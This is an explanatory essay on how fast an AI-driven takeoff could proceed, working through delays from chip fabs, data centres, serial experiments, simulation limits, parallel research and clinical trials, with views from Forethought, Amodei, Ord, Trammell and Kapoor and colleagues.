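| Data-centre building like Abilene's first | 16 months | 2 months of use | 20 months of use |
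| Fab on TSMC's Taichung schedule, volume production | About 36 months | 18 months too late | Ready as takeoff ends |

If chip design took no time, a few of the new chips would be in use before the end of the shorter takeoff, but volume production would not be reached by then. A new data-centre building could open in time if it already had power and a supply of chips.

The stock of chips would still grow during an 18-month takeoff, because companies would keep receiving chips and buildings they had ordered before it began. Gan's eightfold growth in computing would have to come mostly from such orders, so a model of a takeoff this short can reasonably assume that growth in advance. A model in which new chip designs immediately increase the supply of computing would overstate the speed of the takeoff.

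That shortcut is less reliable if takeoff lasts 36 months, because the new chip goes into use at month 22, when most of the progress is still to come. On Gan's full-speed path, progress is slow at first and fast at the end. In the 18-month version, capability reaches its halfway point after about 15 months. If takeoff is stretched to 36 months with the other assumptions unchanged, capability would cover only about 17% of the distance by month 22 and reach the halfway point at about month 32.

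Even so, one new chip might not shorten takeoff by much. Suppose its first deployment at month 22 doubled the computing available for research, on top of the growth that Gan already assumes. The pace would rise by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and takeoff would end in month 33 instead of month 36. A doubling is a generous assumption, because a first deployment usually involves few chips. If the same doubling came with volume production at month 34, it would save about two weeks.

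Nobody knows which of the two lengths is more accurate. In December 2025 Eli, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Superintelligence is a later end point than Gan's, since it means AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual work. That leaves a 40% chance that the transition takes more than three years or never finishes. In that case, a chip designed on the first day would have time to reach volume production, and a fab begun that day might too.

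## Could much more capable AI remove the waits?

The delays in takeoff models are mostly those of current technology. Some researchers expect a much more capable AI to invent processes that avoid them. Others reply that people or robots would have to build and test the faster process with existing equipment, which limits how soon the first improvement could arrive.

### Could computing power double in a day?

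Forethought makes the boldest case that the delays can shrink. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes three years. If it doubled every day, the same increase would take ten days, about 100 times faster. Forethought thinks this pace is possible in principle for at least two of its three loops.

In software, developers can make and test some improvements to a finished model within a day. Epoch AI has estimated that selected improvements of this kind each help as much as multiplying computing power by five to 30, or between two and five doublings. Forethought expects such improvements to run out eventually, after which progress would depend on how long it takes to train a new model.

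The argument that much more capable AI could shorten the wait for chips relies on a comparison with fruit flies. A fruit fly population can double in days, and every fly has a brain, so living things can already copy computing tissue that quickly. Forethought adds that machines designed to copy themselves might be even faster, since evolution probably hasn't found the fastest method.

Forethought presents the one-day figure as a theoretical limit and says the real maximum is hard to estimate well. It notes that, unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and that hardware as flexible as a chip may take longer to make. Regulation could also slow progress, or AI could reach physical limits before it reached top speed.

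The comparison also mixes two measures that Ord keeps apart:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth per generation)

A fruit fly needs about ten days to grow from egg to adult, but a female can lay hundreds of eggs. If a generation takes 12 days and each female leaves 100 daughters, the population doubles every 1.8 days, even though each fly still takes about ten days to mature. If one fab could somehow produce 100 new fabs in three years, chip-making capacity would double every five and a half months. For capacity to double every day, with each fab still producing 100 more, the new fabs and everything inside them would have to be ready in about a week.

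A fly's egg also contains all the machinery it needs to turn food into a fly, whereas a fab depends on machines from a long chain of other companies. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* therefore considers the whole production loop, including solar panels, fabs and robots, and says that no one knows how quickly that loop could copy itself. The fruit fly is good evidence that the laws of physics allow fast copying, but it doesn't show how long engineers would need to achieve it starting from today's fabs.

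### The marginal returns to intelligence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a more moderate view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Amodei suggests applying this idea from economics to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

He names several limits on what more capable AI could do. Physical processes take time, good data are scarce, and some systems are too complex to predict or control easily. People add constraints, such as the bureaucracy around clinical trials, and the laws of physics cannot be broken. He expects these limits to hold AI back a lot at first, but expects it to find ways around most of them over time, for example by developing a test in cells that replaces one in live animals.

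Amodei guesses that powerful AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent matters more than lengthy experiments. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times more often.

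Amodei's arithmetic roughly works. If major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times more frequent, while the other half continues as before, biology moves 5.5 times as fast and makes 55 years of progress in ten. His forecast is mainly about throughput and doesn't require any experiment to get shorter, because he believes that most of the discoveries are independent and that researchers could pursue many at once.

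Discoveries that depend on one another are harder to speed up. If three have to follow in order and each needs four years of experiments, they take 12 years. Amodei accepts this limit and is very sceptical that biology could advance 100 years in one year, because scientists have to repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

His forecast for medicine also depends on much shorter trials. He allows about a year to develop a drug from start to finish, whereas clinical development alone took ten years in 2025. His precedent is the COVID-19 vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. Nine months is roughly the time from the first injection in Moderna's trials to the vaccine's authorisation. Two months after that injection, the earliest volunteers would have been only about a month past their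 second dose, and phase 3 hadn't begun. Approval then would have meant accepting a vaccine without direct evidence from a large trial that it prevented disease.

### The first wait comes at the old speed

In a simple example of the problem with inventing a faster process, the first generation of equipment takes four years to produce, and each generation halves the delay in producing the next.

| Generation of equipment | Wait (years) | Total elapsed (years) |
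|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 6 |
| Third | 1 | 7 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Fifth | 0.25 | 7.75 |
| All later generations together | 0.25 | 8 |

The infinite series takes eight years in total, and the first gain comes after four. Ord finds the same arithmetic in a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one, and the whole series takes four years.

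If each wait is a fraction q of the one before, the total is

total time = first wait / (1 − q)

If the first wait is four years and each generation halves the next wait (q = 0.5), the waits total eight years. If each generation cut the next wait by 90%, the total would be 4.4 years, but the first gain would still come only after four years. If each generation cut the next wait by only a quarter, the total would be 16 years.

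The total is finite only if the waits shrink quickly enough. Waits of 4, 4/2, 4/3 and 4/4 years, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, and the first ten generations take almost 12 years. Ord thinks the waits are more likely to stop shrinking at some minimum. If that minimum is six months, the first ten generations in the halving example take 10.5 years.

Trammell gives a similar argument about a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. Once they have better robots, they may be able to rebuild the factory much faster.

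The sequence is too pessimistic in assuming that nothing improves during the first four years. AI can speed up work already under way, as TSMC found when validating new tools. If thinking takes up a quarter of every wait and AI makes it instant, the first wait falls from four years to three and the total to six. Forethought also expects developers to use AI from the faster loops to invent quicker ways of building fabs. The first new equipment might then be far better than what people would have designed. But its makers can shorten the first wait only if they find a substitute for some of the waiting.

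### Simulating the experiment

Simulation could replace some experiments by calculating their results. Chip engineers already simulate individual manufacturing steps, for example to predict how far implanted atoms spread when a furnace heats the silicon. If a new process needs five rounds of 130 days each, and simulation replaces three of them almost instantly, the total falls from 650 days to about 260.

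However, engineers have to check their models against wafers that have been through the fab. A model is therefore most reliable for small changes to a familiar process and least reliable for a new material, where it would save the most time. It can also leave out interactions between steps, which seems to be why Rapidus struggled with its memory cells.

Biologists hope to build virtual cells, computer models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or an altered gene. Amodei suggests that more accurate models of cells and animals, or even simulations, could reduce the number of human trials a treatment needs. This would help most with drugs against ageing, because ageing takes decades.

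His proof of principle is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than decades of physics modelling had done. AlphaFold could replace new experiments because it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over five decades. A virtual cell needs a comparable record of how cells change. Amodei, who once collected such data himself, says that even huge datasets are noisy and often don't show which type of cell a protein came from or what stage of division the cell had reached. Robots could collect better data on many cells at once, but they would have to do so before a virtual cell could replace any experiments.

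A simulation can also be slower than the real thing. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper, counts physical systems among the problems that computers have to solve one step at a time, because each step depends on the result of the last. More chips don't shorten such a calculation. A standard simulation of a protein's atoms advances about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, so one millisecond of movement takes 500 billion steps, or about 19 months at 10,000 steps a second.

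AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape directly, without simulating the intermediate steps of folding. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) builds on the idea that a model that works entirely in parallel can't solve inherently serial problems. Such a model may still give a useful approximation, but researchers can't know in advance which slow processes have a shortcut like AlphaFold's.

### Running many options at once

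Researchers can also avoid waiting for one attempt to fail before starting the next. If an attempt takes 130 days and has a 20% chance of success, a team that tries one idea at a time needs five attempts on average, or 650 days. With ten independent attempts at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

and the project takes an average of 146 days. With 100 at once, success in the first round is almost certain, but it still takes 130 days.

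Running projects in parallel is a strategy older than AI. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) built on research for the US Air Force in which RAND had concluded that parallel projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. The case for them was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance.

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), Trammell considers what happens when AI supplies almost unlimited researchers. He proposes that useful research effort equals the smaller of two amounts: the researchers and equipment available, or the amount that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. He calls these tools parallelisation technology. They include software that coordinates teams of AI agents, and an accurate simulator of a production line, which lets engineers test many changes at once. If a company's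 tools can coordinate only 1,000 agents on a problem, a million agents will achieve no more than 1,000 would.

Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of researchers, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the technology itself, the explosion happens more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

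According to Trammell, AI research can't run entirely in parallel because some calculations have to wait for earlier ones and researchers need to learn from one another's results. Nor could they try every possible model. If a model has 10 trillion parameters and each can only be 0 or 1, there are already 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions of it, too many to store in a space the size of the visible universe.

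AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In the example above, if all ten attempts depend on the same idea, the chance of success stays at 20%.

There is little evidence on where the limit lies. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Until someone does this, forecasts that assume each added AI researcher contributes the same amount will probably overstate how fast very large groups will progress.

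### Paying for idle capacity

Paying more can shorten some waits, as it does for the customers who buy hot lots. The queueing formula for a single machine implies that cutting a computing cluster's use from 95% to 50% of capacity would let an experiment finish in a seventh of the time, but the owner would need 1.9 times as many chips for the same work. Real clusters can run many experiments side by side, so their queues are usually shorter and extra chips help less.

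Better AI could make this substitute less attractive for chips. 80,000 Hours considers a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and earns $20 to $200 an hour by doing the work of a skilled employee. Leaving 10,000 of these chips idle for a day would lose $4.8 million to $48 million in revenue, compared with $480,000 in running costs.

Keeping spare equipment is more promising where the equipment is cheap compared with the AI that would be idle without it. A company with a billion dollars' worth of chips and no electricity could afford a warehouse of spare transformers. But manufacturers have to build the spares first, and a company that orders one today still has to wait two to four years for it.

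### Accepting an early measure

Researchers often measure something that predicts the final result, such as how an idea performs in a small AI model or when a patient's tumour returns, instead of waiting for the result itself. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve extrapolation from small AI models to large ones.

How much an early measure helps depends on how researchers use it. In an invented example, 10 of 100 drug candidates work. A one-month test passes 80% of those and 20% of the others, so 26 candidates pass, of which eight work. If researchers use the test to choose which candidates enter long trials, it triples the share that work and avoids 74 trials, but it loses two good drugs. If doctors used every drug that passed, without long trials, more than two-thirds of those drugs would be useless.

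A more capable AI could make this problem worse, because it would search harder for whatever raises the score. The Illinois enzymes, for example, adapted to a chemical in the test mixture. Checking the measure also takes time. To learn whether a blood test at one month predicts health after two years, researchers have to follow some patients for two years. They can then reuse the test for similar treatments, but a drug that works in a new way may need a new check.

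Better drugs would shorten trials more directly. Amodei says that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The number of participants a trial needs is roughly proportional to

(variation between patients / size of the effect)²

A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many people. At the same rate of recruitment, enrolment would take about four months instead of the 16 it took in 2025. Regulators also have a faster route for some promising drugs. But following up each patient would take as long as before, unless a strong effect showed up sooner.

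### When people set the pace

Regulators, hospitals and managers have to agree to most of these substitutes. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. It describes the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles as technological determinism, and gives Amodei's compressed century as an example.

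The label doesn't fit Amodei very well. He lists human constraints himself and writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The disagreement is over how quickly the constraints will give way. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat them as permanent either. They criticise people who observe that clinical trials take years and end the discussion there, and they want to know what prevents drug developers from testing more on computers and how regulators could change.

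The COVID-19 vaccines support their view of what sets the pace, because most of the time saved came from spending more and accepting more risk, without superhuman AI. The vaccines also show that institutions can move very quickly when they have a strong enough reason, and a remarkable new drug might give them one. But most drugs aren't developed during a pandemic, and it is unclear whether the FDA's pilot of faster reviews will continue.

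People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI companies don't need most of these institutions at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if better software is enough to keep progress accelerating, hardware constraints won't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. A company could improve its software inside its existing data centres. According to 80,000 Hours, few people now expect this to happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time. The faster camp expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an accelerating expansion of industry, while the slower camp expects everything to speed up gradually over 5 to 20 years.

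Kapoor and colleagues take self-improving AI seriously but see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. If that gap persists, the software loop will depend on human judgement for longer than people who predict faster progress expect.

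The two sides are partly answering different questions. An AI system could become far more capable within a year while hospitals and power grids changed little. It is harder to say what that system could do next, once it needed information from the physical world.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would first invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Developers could then gather enough data for most jobs in a few months, instead of the years or decades that current methods might need. This is plausible for work where each example is short, such as repairing a machine or assembling a rack. The new method would help less where each example takes a long time to produce. An AI that could learn from ten patients instead of 1,000 would avoid most of the recruitment, but it would still have to wait two years to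 learn how those ten patients were after two years.
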